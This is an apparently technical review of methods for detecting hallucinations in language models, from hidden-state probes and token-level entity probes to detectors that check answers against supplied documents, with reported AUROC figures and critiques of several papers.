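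*INSIDE* itself reports a fairer comparison on TruthfulQA. EigenScore's best accuracy was 81.3%, with the help of 50 prompts from the benchmark, while an earlier method that trained 1,024 classifiers on the same benchmark reached 83.3%. Computing an EigenScore requires no labels, although Chen, Liu and colleagues used labelled answers to choose the threshold behind their accuracy figure. The method is therefore attractive when labelled answers of the right kind are scarce, provided the operator has the time and compute to generate ten answers instead of one.

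### Truth subspaces and averages over layers

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace of the hidden states. Lee and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their method takes δ as the first direction, finds the second direction that adds the most information about the labels, and fits a logistic regression to a hidden state's position along both. It reached 0.910, compared with 0.952 for a probe that could use every direction. The test is only approximate because the original proposal also uses labels for whether a statement is affirmative or negated, which these datasets lack.

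A probe restricted to a three-direction subspace beat the full probe when trained on 200 or fewer labeled examples, because having so few directions prevents overfitting. With 500 or more, the full probe was better.

Another option is to combine several layers, which avoids having to choose one. Lee and colleagues' LayerMix scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, trains a separate regularized probe on each of the best five, and averages their probabilities. Its AUROC of 0.954 is hardly better than the 0.952 of the best single layer, but finding that layer requires setting aside extra labelled data, which LayerMix doesn't need. The additional work takes about 35 seconds. Averaging all layers gave an AUROC of 0.944, and a more complex method that learns how to combine layers gave 0.928.

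Guo and colleagues studied the same choice in HalluTracer, which averages the logits of one probe per layer. They tested six models on three of their benchmarks that put a true or false statement in the prompt. In all 18 cases, the average over all layers beat the single layer that did best in training, by 0.006 to 0.052 AUROC. Replacing the equal weights with Fisher weights didn't help, as the mean AUROC was 0.896 with them and 0.897 without. Layers largely repeat one another's information, so reweighting them gains little. Fisher weights also require estimating 528 variances and covariances for a model with 32 layers. When Guo and colleagues cut the data for these estimates to a sixteenth, the Fisher version did worse than the plain average in every case, by up to 0.092.

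### Attention probes and small neural networks

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight. An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasize. It has an extra list of numbers q, and the weight of token j is

αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(q·hₖ) over all tokens k.

The probe then averages the hidden states with these weights and applies the usual linear formula to the result. If q·h is 2 for one token out of ten and 0 for the others, that token gets 45% of the weight instead of 10%.

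Miftakhova and Zaytsev found attention probes useful for reading questions before the model answers, where a few tokens, such as an obscure name, may carry most of the information. Attention probes beat linear ones by up to 0.231 in AUROC. The linear probe in that comparison read the last layer, which is usually a weak choice, so the advantage over a linear probe on a better layer may be smaller. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best probe that read only the question was on average 6.6% behind the best method that could also use the answer.

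A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, so its boundary between good and bad answers can be curved. On prepared answers, this makes almost no difference. The two kinds of probe differed by at most 0.002 across the nine combinations Lee and colleagues tested, and by at most 0.01 across the twelve Aiersilan tested.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports a much larger advantage for the MLP when scoring single tokens in text that models wrote themselves. The MLP raised AUROC from 0.902 to 0.953 on LongFact and from 0.834 to 0.922 on TriviaQA. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the linear probe had the higher AUROC (0.965 against 0.955) but slightly lower recall at a false positive rate of 10%. However, the paper's AUROC and accuracy figures for each probe are identical to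 four decimal places on every dataset. These measures almost never coincide, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence that curved boundaries help with single tokens, though they may well do so.

Making a probe more complex can also make it less accurate. Lee and colleagues built eleven more complex detectors, some based on how hidden states change from layer to layer, that scored between 0.680 and 0.890. Several of them discard the original hidden state, and none is a published method used in the setting it was designed for, so the result is mainly a reason to try regularized logistic regression first.

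### From readable to known

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain enough information for a simple formula to predict the labels. This conclusion is safer when the probe is simple, because a flexible probe could itself do much of the computation needed to predict the labels. Lee and colleagues also trained probes on random labels and got AUROCs of about 0.5, so their results on the real labels are not an artifact of fitting. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes.

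Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied cases where a model apparently does not use enough of the information in its hidden state. They gave models short factual questions and looked at the point just before the answer. They counted the correct answer as readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. They then checked whether the model ranked that token first at the end. In a substantial fraction of the failures, the correct token was readable but the model ranked another token first.

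The first token depends on a margin, the final logit of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival, so information can be readable without deciding that token. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state to raise support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, this made the correct token win in most failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, because a correct first token doesn't guarantee the rest.

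To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden states along it and watch the output. Lee and colleagues did this with δ in Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing hidden states toward the hallucinated side made the model less truthful on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, and removing δ made it more truthful. This is some evidence that the direction affects the model's choices, but it comes from one model choosing between prepared answers. The same kind of direction failed to detect errors in answers that a Qwen model had written.

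Even a direction that the model uses may represent something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject. Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in text, and a model can use that association to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. For an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston, a model may have no such association and just name a plausible city.

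To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model answers. They classed an error as driven by an association if this changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were of this kind. Existing detectors separated them from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. Training the model to decline such questions also worked less well for association-driven errors, with a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 82% for the others.

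Part of this difference comes from the method, since Cheang and colleagues selected the first group for behaving like correct answers under one internal test. But the group also resembled correct answers when the researchers disturbed other parts of the computation. This similarity matters in practice because these errors are more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular.

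A probe that has learned to detect missing recall can flag invented details about Brenda Johnston and still give a low score to the false statement "Barack Obama was born in Chicago". The score measures only whether a hidden state more closely resembles those of correct answers or those of answers labelled bad, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model "knows" its answer is wrong.

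## Flagging invented names, dates and citations as text is written

A single score for a whole answer doesn't help much when the answer is long. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro check about 77,000 detailed answers written by Gemma-3-12B, an open model. The average answer contained 65 checkable details, of which 42 were supported, 15 were not, and 8 had insufficient evidence either way. Nearly every such answer would warrant a flag, but the flag wouldn't show the reader where the errors are. A token-level probe scores each token as the model writes it, so an interface can highlight only the invented date in a sentence.

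### Why entities rather than claims

Obeso and colleagues trained token-level probes to flag invented entities (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations). Most fact-checking pipelines work on claims instead. A claim is usually complete only at the end of a sentence, and pipelines often rewrite it to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name. The rewritten claim no longer lines up with the answer's tokens, so its label can't be assigned to particular hidden states.

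An entity is a run of consecutive tokens in the original text, and a probe can score it as soon as the model has written it. This approach relies on most false claims containing an invented or misused entity. Obeso and colleagues think this is typically the case, but give no figure.

Their labelling model returns the shortest span that names the entity, such as "Sarah Chen" rather than "Dr. Sarah Chen from MIT". A program discards any span that doesn't match the answer word for word, including any that the labelling model invented. In one case, the model flagged a $5 million investment by Accel Partners that the answer had never mentioned. Each token in a matched span gets that span's label, 1 for hallucinated or 0 for supported, and all other tokens get 0.

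The main training set has about 22,000 long answers from five models and 3,000 short trivia answers. Labelling costs about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the long answers.

### Training on the highest-scoring token

Copying a span's label to all its tokens creates a problem. Suppose an answer wrongly says that someone was "born in 2002", and the labelling model marks the whole phrase. The only wrong token may be the final "02", but the labels also train the probe to flag "born" and "in". Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

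L = (1 − ω) · Σ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss for one example, y is a label and p is the probe's score. The first sum covers every token i. The weight wᵢ is 10 inside a labelled span and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary tokens greatly outnumber entity tokens. The second sum covers every labelled span s and uses only the highest score in the span.

With some made-up scores, the phrase gives these losses before weighting:

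| Token | Score | Loss if the span is hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| born | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| in | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 02 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The token losses add up to 6.32, mostly from low scores on words that are not wrong. The span loss is only 0.11, because the span needs only one high score. If the date were correct, the same scores would give a span loss of 2.30, and training would lower the score of "02". A supported entity has a low span loss only if all its tokens score low.

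During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token loss is more useful at first because it trains the probe on every token, whereas the span loss would train it only on whichever token happens to score highest. Later, the span loss lets the probe focus on the most informative token.

That token is not always the last one. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Snel and Oh on RAGTruth, in which the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities detected the first token of a hallucinated span with an AUROC near 0.8 but did little better than guessing on the tokens after it. Taking the maximum works in either case because it doesn't depend on where the signal is.

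### Accuracy on LongFact

Obeso and colleagues tested the probes on each model's answers to 1,000 LongFact prompts kept out of training. An entity's score was the highest score among its tokens.

| Model | Probe | AUROC | Recall at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear | 0.854 | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With adapters | 0.894 | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Linear | 0.867 | 64.5% |
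| Llama-3.3-70B | With adapters | 0.905 | 72.3% |

The adapters, explained below, change the model's own computation. No uncertainty measure in the same test exceeded an AUROC of 0.76. The probes did slightly better on LongFact++, reaching 0.927 for the 70-billion-parameter model with adapters. Probes for three other models, each trained on only 2,000 answers, had AUROCs of 0.820 to 0.848 without adapters and 0.873 to 0.895 with them. Performance was similar for dates, people, organisations and other entity types.

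The linear probes might do better at another layer. Obeso and colleagues read hidden states 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Liang and Wang searched for the best layer for their own token-level probe on the same model and chose layer 22.

These test conditions favour the probe. The training and test prompts come from the same collections, and all of them ask for as many specific details as possible, which encourages invention. The AUROC also covers only entities that the labelling model marked, whereas in live use the probe scores every token with no entities marked. A high score on an ordinary word such as "however" would be a false alarm, but it would not affect the reported AUROC. The training loss has a similar gap, since tokens outside the labelled spans get less weight as ω rises and none when it reaches 1.

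Prasad and colleagues use a separate probe to find the entities. It is a small four-layer network that reads Gemma's hidden states at layer 20 and predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. An attention probe then reads the hidden states of each entity's tokens at layers 20 and 30 and estimates whether the entity is hallucinated. They found that separating these two tasks was critical for a reliable detector. The separation causes a short delay, because the attention probe needs the complete entity.

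The attention probe had an AUROC of 0.94 when it was given entity boundaries marked by Gemini. In live use, with boundaries from the first probe and a fixed threshold of 0.7, 85% to 88% of the flags were right, but the system caught only 56% to 61% of the hallucinated entities. At the lower rates, in an answer with 15 invented details, the system would catch about eight, miss seven and raise one or two false alarms. The first probe's boundaries may have caused some of the misses, but so may the further training that Prasad and colleagues gave the model after fitting the probes. AUROC and recall also measure different things, so the figures don't show how much accuracy was lost.

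### Adapters and the KL penalty

A linear probe has to use the hidden states as they are, but low-rank adapters (LoRA) let training change them by adding relatively few weights. A layer multiplies its input by large weight matrices. LoRA leaves each such matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have only 131,072 weights.

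Obeso and colleagues put adapters in every layer before the one the probe reads and trained them together with the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, this took less than two hours on one H100 GPU. The AUROC rises because the adapters learn to make hallucinated entities easier to separate from supported ones. The higher score is therefore weaker evidence about what the original model's hidden states contained than a linear probe's score would be.

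The adapters alter layers that also help produce the next-token probabilities, so they change what the model writes. With adapters and no safeguard, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers, it chose the altered model's answer over the original's only 35.9% of the time.

The remedy is to penalise changes in the next-token probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change at one position as

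KL = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / p₀(v)],

where the sum covers every possible next token v, p₀ is the original model's probability for it and p is the altered model's. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the altered one gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is 0.005. A shift to 72% and 28% gives 0.10. The full training loss is (1 − λ) times the probe's loss plus λ times the average divergence, so a larger λ keeps the model closer to the original.

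| Setup for Llama-3.1-8B | KL | Preferred to original | MMLU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

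The language-modelling penalty penalises the altered model for predicting the next token of its training text poorly. The adapter results on LongFact above use this penalty by default, so the 0.894 comes from a model that writes noticeably worse answers than the original. With a strong KL penalty (λ = 0.5), the model's output barely changes, and the probe keeps about nine tenths of the adapters' gain in AUROC.

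The 52.8% is poor evidence that the adapters improve the model's writing. At λ = 0.9999, where the probe's loss has almost no weight, the figure was 46.3%, so differences of a few points may be noise.

Some of the changes in output might be welcome. With a weak penalty and a probe on the last layer, the altered models seemed to express uncertainty more readily. When asked about collagen for arthritis, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave full references for the studies it cited. The altered model also cited studies, but wrote in its reference list that it could not find them. Obeso and colleagues present these examples as anecdotes, and an operator who wants a detector may not want the model's answers to change as well. The operator could generate answers with the original model and run the altered one over them, but that would add a second pass through a large model.

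### Scoring claims and longer spans

*Simple Factuality Probes* (Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe on the hidden states of open models, with up to 405 billion parameters, to give each claim one factuality score. The probe can flag a false statement in which every name is real, because the label applies to the whole statement. But it can't score a claim until the claim is complete, and it doesn't identify which words are wrong.

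No common test shows which unit works better. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), which detects hallucinated spans from hidden states, leaves claim-level probes out of its comparison because a single score per claim can't be mapped onto tokens. It labels each token as the start of a hallucinated span, the continuation of one, or outside any span. In two of its test sets, drawn from small models' answers to questions, the spans average 12 and 27 tokens. Detecting them is closer to flagging claims, since they are much longer than the typical entity that Obeso and colleagues labelled.

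Longer spans also make neighbouring words more informative. Itkin found that in RAGTruth, a word that follows a hallucinated word is hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a word that follows a supported one. Itkin's detector uses no hidden states from the generator. A network that scored each word separately had an AUROC of 0.765, while one of similar size that read the whole sequence had an AUROC of 0.840.

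A probe may gain less from this, because attention has already brought earlier context into each hidden state. But the same sequence network also raised the score of a detector based on another model's attention weights from 0.73 to 0.838, so a probe may still gain something. The network reads text in both directions, so it needs later words to score earlier ones and can't be used unchanged while text is being written.

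Liang and Wang limited detection to entities, replaced the linear probe with a multilayer perceptron, and changed the loss. The new loss gives less weight to tokens the probe already classifies correctly, uses a weighted average of the scores in a span instead of the maximum, and penalises high scores on too many tokens. Removing the span term lowered AUROC by only 0.013 but lowered recall at a 10% false positive rate by 17 percentage points, which suggests that scoring whole spans matters most when false alarms must be rare.

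Their figures need caution for two reasons besides the matching AUROC and accuracy columns. They report that removing a KL penalty lowered AUROC by 0.023, but they also say the language model was frozen, which would have made the penalty zero throughout. On an augmented version of LongFact, the perceptron had a higher AUROC than the linear probe (0.940 against 0.889) but caught only 8% of hallucinated tokens at the threshold used, compared with 58% for the linear probe.

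### What entity probes miss

The main gap in this approach is false claims about how real things are related. For example, in an answer about a woman with mania three days after giving birth, Llama-3.3-70B wrote that lithium and valproate are "generally considered compatible with breastfeeding". Obeso and colleagues judge that this overstates lithium's safety and could be dangerous.

Some of the longer phrases that the labelling model marks contain errors of this kind. In a summary of a legal case, the labelling model and the probe both flagged the invented detail "at his residence in San Diego". But Obeso and colleagues do not report recall for wrong relations separately, so it could be much lower than the overall AUROC suggests.

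*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) links plausible errors of this kind to how linearly a model represents a relation, such as a person's birthplace. A relation is more linear the better a single linear formula maps each subject's hidden state to that of the matching object. Across 15 relations, linearity strongly predicted whether models would invent an object for a subject they had never seen. It also predicted whether a made-up object for a known subject would be of the right type. If a model gives a real but wrong city as a birthplace, the answer contains no invented name for a probe to detect. The paper doesn't establish that linearity causes these errors.

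Reasoning errors may not involve a named entity. For example, a dropped minus sign can make the rest of a calculation wrong, and a web search for names and dates would not reveal it. The entity probes work to some extent on mathematics, but other researchers have trained detectors directly on reasoning errors. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies probes to each step of a model's written reasoning. With the same labels, changing how the hidden states of a step are combined improved AUROC by about 3% to 6% over a global average.

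Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that steps are hard to separate in free-form text. They return to single tokens, but with a separate fine-tuned model rather than a probe on the generator. Four other models mark the faulty passages in mathematical solutions, and the detector is trained on a weighted average of their marks. On faulty solutions to problems from Math-500, a standard test set, a detector with 0.6 billion parameters had a token-level F1 of 0.64, up from 0.10 before training. On correct solutions, it wrongly flagged about 5% of tokens. A version with 8 billion parameters cut that to about 1% but was hardly any better at finding errors. Unlike a probe, either version needs its own pass over the text.

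Entity probes are also unsuited to checking an answer against a supplied document. If a patient's record gives a dose of 5 mg and the model's summary gives 50 mg, a web search can't settle which is right. Labels based on public facts therefore can't be used to train a probe to make the comparison.

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect this kind of error in three tasks where a model writes from supplied material. They labelled hallucinated spans in text that models had written and in reference texts that people had edited to contain errors. On the task they were trained for, the probes were reliable at many layers and reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4. They did poorly when tested on a different task, or when trained on the edited errors and tested on errors that models had made.

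## Checking an answer against supplied documents

Suppose a document defines a "turkey" in bowling as three consecutive strikes, but a model given that document generates an answer that defines it as four. When the model processes "four", attention brings in information from the document's "three", so the hidden state at "four" can reflect both the claim and the evidence against it. A probe can therefore detect the conflict even though it reads hidden states only at the answer's tokens.

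This error comes from an early test of the idea, which CH-Wang and colleagues published in December 2023. Llama-2-13B summarised news articles, continued conversations from a supplied fact and described restaurants from short records. Three annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change for each answer to be grounded, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them had marked it. The best probes combined the hidden states of every layer. The table gives their F1 on whole answers, next to the F1 of a separate professional annotator and of random guessing at the most favourable rate:

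| Task | Probe | Human annotator | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Guessing scores well where errors are common, and 70% of the conversation replies contained one. The probe's higher F1 than the human annotator also doesn't show that it finds more real errors. Both scores measure agreement with the original annotators, who agreed only moderately among themselves about which answers contained an error, and the probe was trained on their labels. When the task was to mark the spans containing errors, the probe led only on news summaries.

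At every layer, probes detected claims with no counterpart in the document more easily than claims that contradicted it. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may contradict a document because it misunderstood the text, and may add claims because it failed to find the information it needed there.

### Reliance on documents and on stored knowledge

A trained probe produces a score without an explanation. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that answers depart from their documents because the model uses too little of the document and too much of what it learned in training. Their detector, also called ReDeEP, scores the model's use of each separately.

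The score for document use comes from attention. Each layer's attention consists of several heads with their own weights, so different heads can draw on different earlier tokens. Some of them, called copying heads, make the model more likely to output the tokens they attend to. For one head and one answer token, Sun and colleagues compute an "external context score" in three steps:

1. Take the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention from the head.
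2. Average the hidden states of these tokens at the last layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's own last-layer hidden state. It is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The score can be low because the head attends to the wrong passage, or because it attends to the right one but the information gets lost before the last layer.

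The score for stored knowledge comes from the feed-forward networks, which seem to hold much of what a model learned in training. It uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state and so gives the next-token probabilities at that point. Sun and colleagues do this just before and just after a feed-forward network, which gives two sets of probabilities, p and q. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

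JSD = ½ Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / m(v)] + ½ Σ q(v) ln [q(v) / m(v)],

where m is the average of p and q. Suppose a patient's record gives a dose of 5 mg, and before the feed-forward network the probabilities are 80% for "5" and 20% for "50". If the network reverses them, the divergence is 0.19. If it only shifts them to 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.002.

The hallucination score of a token is

α · (sum of knowledge scores) − β · (sum of context scores),

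and an answer's score is the average over its tokens. Regression sets the positive weights α and β. The sums cover only copying heads and those late feed-forward networks whose scores rise with hallucination.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score on grounded answers than on hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues then replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with noise and multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes affected the probability of grounded answers more than the same changes to neighbouring parts did. This shows that these heads and networks matter for writing grounded text, but not that they cause naturally occurring hallucinations. The researchers got somewhat better evidence of that by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward networks whenever a token's score was high. GPT-4o judged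 that this reduced hallucinations to some extent.

In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases examined, the model's attention was on text that GPT-4o rated as sufficient to reveal the conflict, so the information must have been lost later in the computation.

Copying heads may not play the same role in other models. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed both kinds of score in Qwen3-0.6B and found no link between copying heads and the context score. Instead, they started with the scores of all 448 heads and 28 feed-forward networks, and used feature selection and a classifier to find the useful ones.

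*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) avoids choosing heads or layers. It measures how much an answer depends on the documents by running the model on the same answer twice, once with the real documents and once with random ones, and comparing the next-token probabilities at each position. The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy, which accounts for how similar the tokens are. In the simplest case, where the real documents make one token certain and the random documents make another certain, the score is 1 − c, where c is the cosine similarity between the two tokens' embeddings. A near-synonym with c = 0.9 scores 0.1, and an unrelated token with c = 0 scores 1.

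To measure how much the model uses stored knowledge, LUMINA applies the logit lens at every layer and tracks the token that the model finally ranks first. This knowledge score is higher if the token reaches its final probability only in the late layers, on the assumption that the model is adding stored knowledge until then. The hallucination score is half the knowledge score minus half the document score, averaged over the answer. Computing it requires no labelled answers.

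Yeh and colleagues object that the ReDeEP paper never checked whether its scores measure reliance on documents or stored knowledge. They tested four predictions about their own scores, for example that the knowledge score should be higher when a model answers without documents. All four predictions held in all four models, which is useful but limited support. The tests used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even a tiny average difference statistically significant, and a score that is right on average can still be unreliable for a single answer.

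An answer can also rely heavily on a document but misstate its contents. CH-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which a man named Deckard can buy a goat for his wife, Iran. The summary "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" is wrong, but it takes nearly all its words from the text, so a detector that measures reliance could easily miss it.

### Features that people can interpret

In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) trained on labels, but first used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into more readable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Because only a few of these numbers, called features, are active (nonzero) at once, a feature often corresponds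 to a recognisable concept. The autoencoder they used for Llama-2-7B has 131,072 features, of which 192 are active at each token.

The RAGLens detector records each feature's highest value anywhere in the answer, because averaging would dilute it. It then keeps the 1,000 features with the most mutual information with the label, meaning those whose values most reduce uncertainty about whether the answer is hallucinated. The final classifier learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the curves' values to get a score. Unlike a linear probe, it can fit nonlinear relationships, but readers can still see how much each feature contributed to the score.

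In Llama-3.1-8B, feature 22790, one of the most predictive, responds to numbers and times that the document doesn't support. For example, it is active at the words "at the age of" when the document mentions no age. Feature 17721 is active on important words that the document does support, and it lowers the score. GPT-5 wrote these descriptions from 24 examples of each feature.

Xiong and colleagues also changed the value of feature 22790 while the model was writing. When they set it to zero, the model continued "at the age of" with an invented 25, but when they set it high, the model wrote "an unspecified age". The feature therefore seems to work more like a warning than a cause of the invention, although the evidence is a few selected examples.

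Because features are active at particular tokens, RAGLens can point a model to the words it should reconsider. Llama-2-7B revised its own answers after receiving warnings, and two people judged a sample of 45. Originally, 32 of these answers contained hallucinations. The number fell to 28 after a general warning and to 25 after a warning that identified the suspect words. This is encouraging, but more than half of the answers still contained hallucinations.

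The autoencoder contributes more to interpretability than to accuracy. When Xiong and colleagues replaced its features with raw numbers from the hidden state, the detector performed about as well with many of them but worse with only a few. An operator who wants only a score may not need an autoencoder, especially since not every model has a public one. The researchers had to train their own for Llama-2-13B and two Qwen3 models.

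### The Grounding Probe

ReDeEP, LUMINA and RAGLens all read the generator in their main tests. The Grounding Probe, which Rathmayr and colleagues introduced in October 2026, reads an observer model instead. The observer receives the documents, the question, the marker "Response:" and the finished answer, in that order, and processes them in one pass without generating any text.

The probe takes the observer's hidden states at a middle layer, averages them over the answer's tokens, then applies the rescaling, principal component analysis and logistic regression described earlier. Once fitted, these steps reduce to one weighted sum of the averaged numbers.

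Rathmayr and colleagues fitted the probe to RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers and tested it on 2,700 others. AUROC rose with the size of the observer, but not by much:

| Observer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 |

All four observers did worst on news summaries, where AUROC was 0.770 to 0.838, compared with 0.858 to 0.870 on question answering and 0.861 to 0.880 on business descriptions. The summaries are RAGTruth's shortest answers and are based on its longest documents, but the researchers found that answer length didn't explain the gap.

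Probes on the observers' hidden states detected unsupported answers better than the observers' own verdicts did. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether any part of the answer was unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The AUROC of this score ranged from 0.418 to 0.728 and was at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same observer. They tried only one prompt, and better wording could narrow the gap. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC of 0.418 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt suited that model badly.

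### Pooled and per-generator results

The Grounding Probe's AUROC of 0.894 is not directly comparable with the 0.746 that Sun and colleagues report for ReDeEP on Llama-2-7B's answers, because it pools answers by six generators, whose hallucination rates range from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. Recognising a generator's style is useful in a pooled test. A detector that knew only which model wrote each answer, and ranked the answers by that model's hallucination rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on the pooled answers but would do no better than guessing on the answers of any single model.

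When Rathmayr and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each of the six generators and averaged the results, the largest observer's score fell from 0.894 to 0.857. Computing it separately for each of the three tasks instead had a similar effect, because hallucination rates also differ between tasks.

For a fair comparison, the detectors have to score answers by the same generator. Two generators appear in the results of all four methods:

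| Method | Use of labelled answers | AUROC, Llama-2-7B | AUROC, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | Choosing and weighting heads and layers | 0.746 | 0.824 |
| LUMINA | None | 0.765 | 0.857 |
| RAGLens | Choosing features and training the classifier | 0.841 | 0.896 |
| Grounding Probe (14B observer) | Training on answers by six generators | 0.842 | 0.916 |

The two methods that train a classifier on many labelled answers perform much better than the two that score reliance. RAGLens and the Grounding Probe are too close to rank, since each generator has only 450 test answers and a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance.

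Rathmayr and colleagues claim less for their probe than this table supports. They say LUMINA scored 0.857 on answers by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Their own probe averages 0.818 on those models' answers, so they conclude that it is less accurate. But Yeh and colleagues report the 0.857 for Llama-2-13B, and the probe scores 0.916 on that model's answers. LUMINA still has the advantage of needing no labels.

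### Reading the observer or the generator

An observer lets one detector check answers by any model, including closed ones, and an operator can change the generator without extracting the new model's hidden states or training a new probe. However, the probe is tied to its observer and can't be expected to work on another. The layer, input template and numerical precision also have to stay the same. The Grounding Probe also gives only one score for the whole answer.

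The observer cannot supply the generator's internal state, which may show, for example, that the generator nearly gave a different answer. This loss may not matter much for checking grounding, because the documents and the answer determine whether the answer is grounded, and the observer has both. It would matter more for a probe meant to detect uncertainty or missing knowledge, which are properties of the generator.

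Rathmayr and colleagues did not apply their probe to a generator's own hidden states, so they did not directly measure how much detection suffers when a different model reads the answer. The loss can't be determined from the table above either, because the 14B observer is larger than both generators. CH-Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test in 2023. They ran Llama-2-13B's answers through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, trained the same kind of probe on each, and found no significant difference in detection between the three models. The models are closely related, which may have helped. Yeh and colleagues found something similar with models that are less alike. LUMINA detected hallucinations in Llama-3-8B's answers at least as well with Llama-2-7B as the reader as it did with Llama-3-8B itself.

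Tan and colleagues had already used the observer approach on a closed generator in 2025, although Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work probing a separate model. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen3-0.6B's internal scores for its own answers about financial reports, then applied it to answers by GPT-4.1 mini. It caught 94% of the hallucinated answers, but 37% of its flags were wrong. The labels came from a span detector and other language models, so these rates partly measure agreement with other automatic checkers.

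*CORTEX* (June 2026) locates unsupported words by running the answer through an observer model twice, once with the documents and once without them. It subtracts one hidden state from the other at each answer token and gives the difference to a classifier. The documents should have a stronger and more consistent effect on grounded words than on invented ones. But a word late in the answer may depend on the documents only through earlier words that already restate them, so the classifier also receives each token's difference minus the attention-weighted average difference of the earlier answer tokens.

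A final step smooths the scores, assuming a 99.3% chance that neighbouring tokens share a label. On both RAGTruth's question-answering part and HalluRAG, the method had the highest token-level AUROC of the six compared. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the researchers had to adapt the other five methods to score single tokens. The method also requires a second pass through the observer.

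Singh, Paudel and Roy (May 2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tried seven small observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They computed eighteen kinds of signal, such as how much each attention head attends to the document and how strongly each feed-forward network responds, rather than giving whole hidden states to a probe. A few signals come from the text alone, including word overlap and the score of a separate hallucination checker. An ensemble of classifiers combines the signals. Attention to the document was the most useful signal, with about half of the total importance in one of the classifiers.

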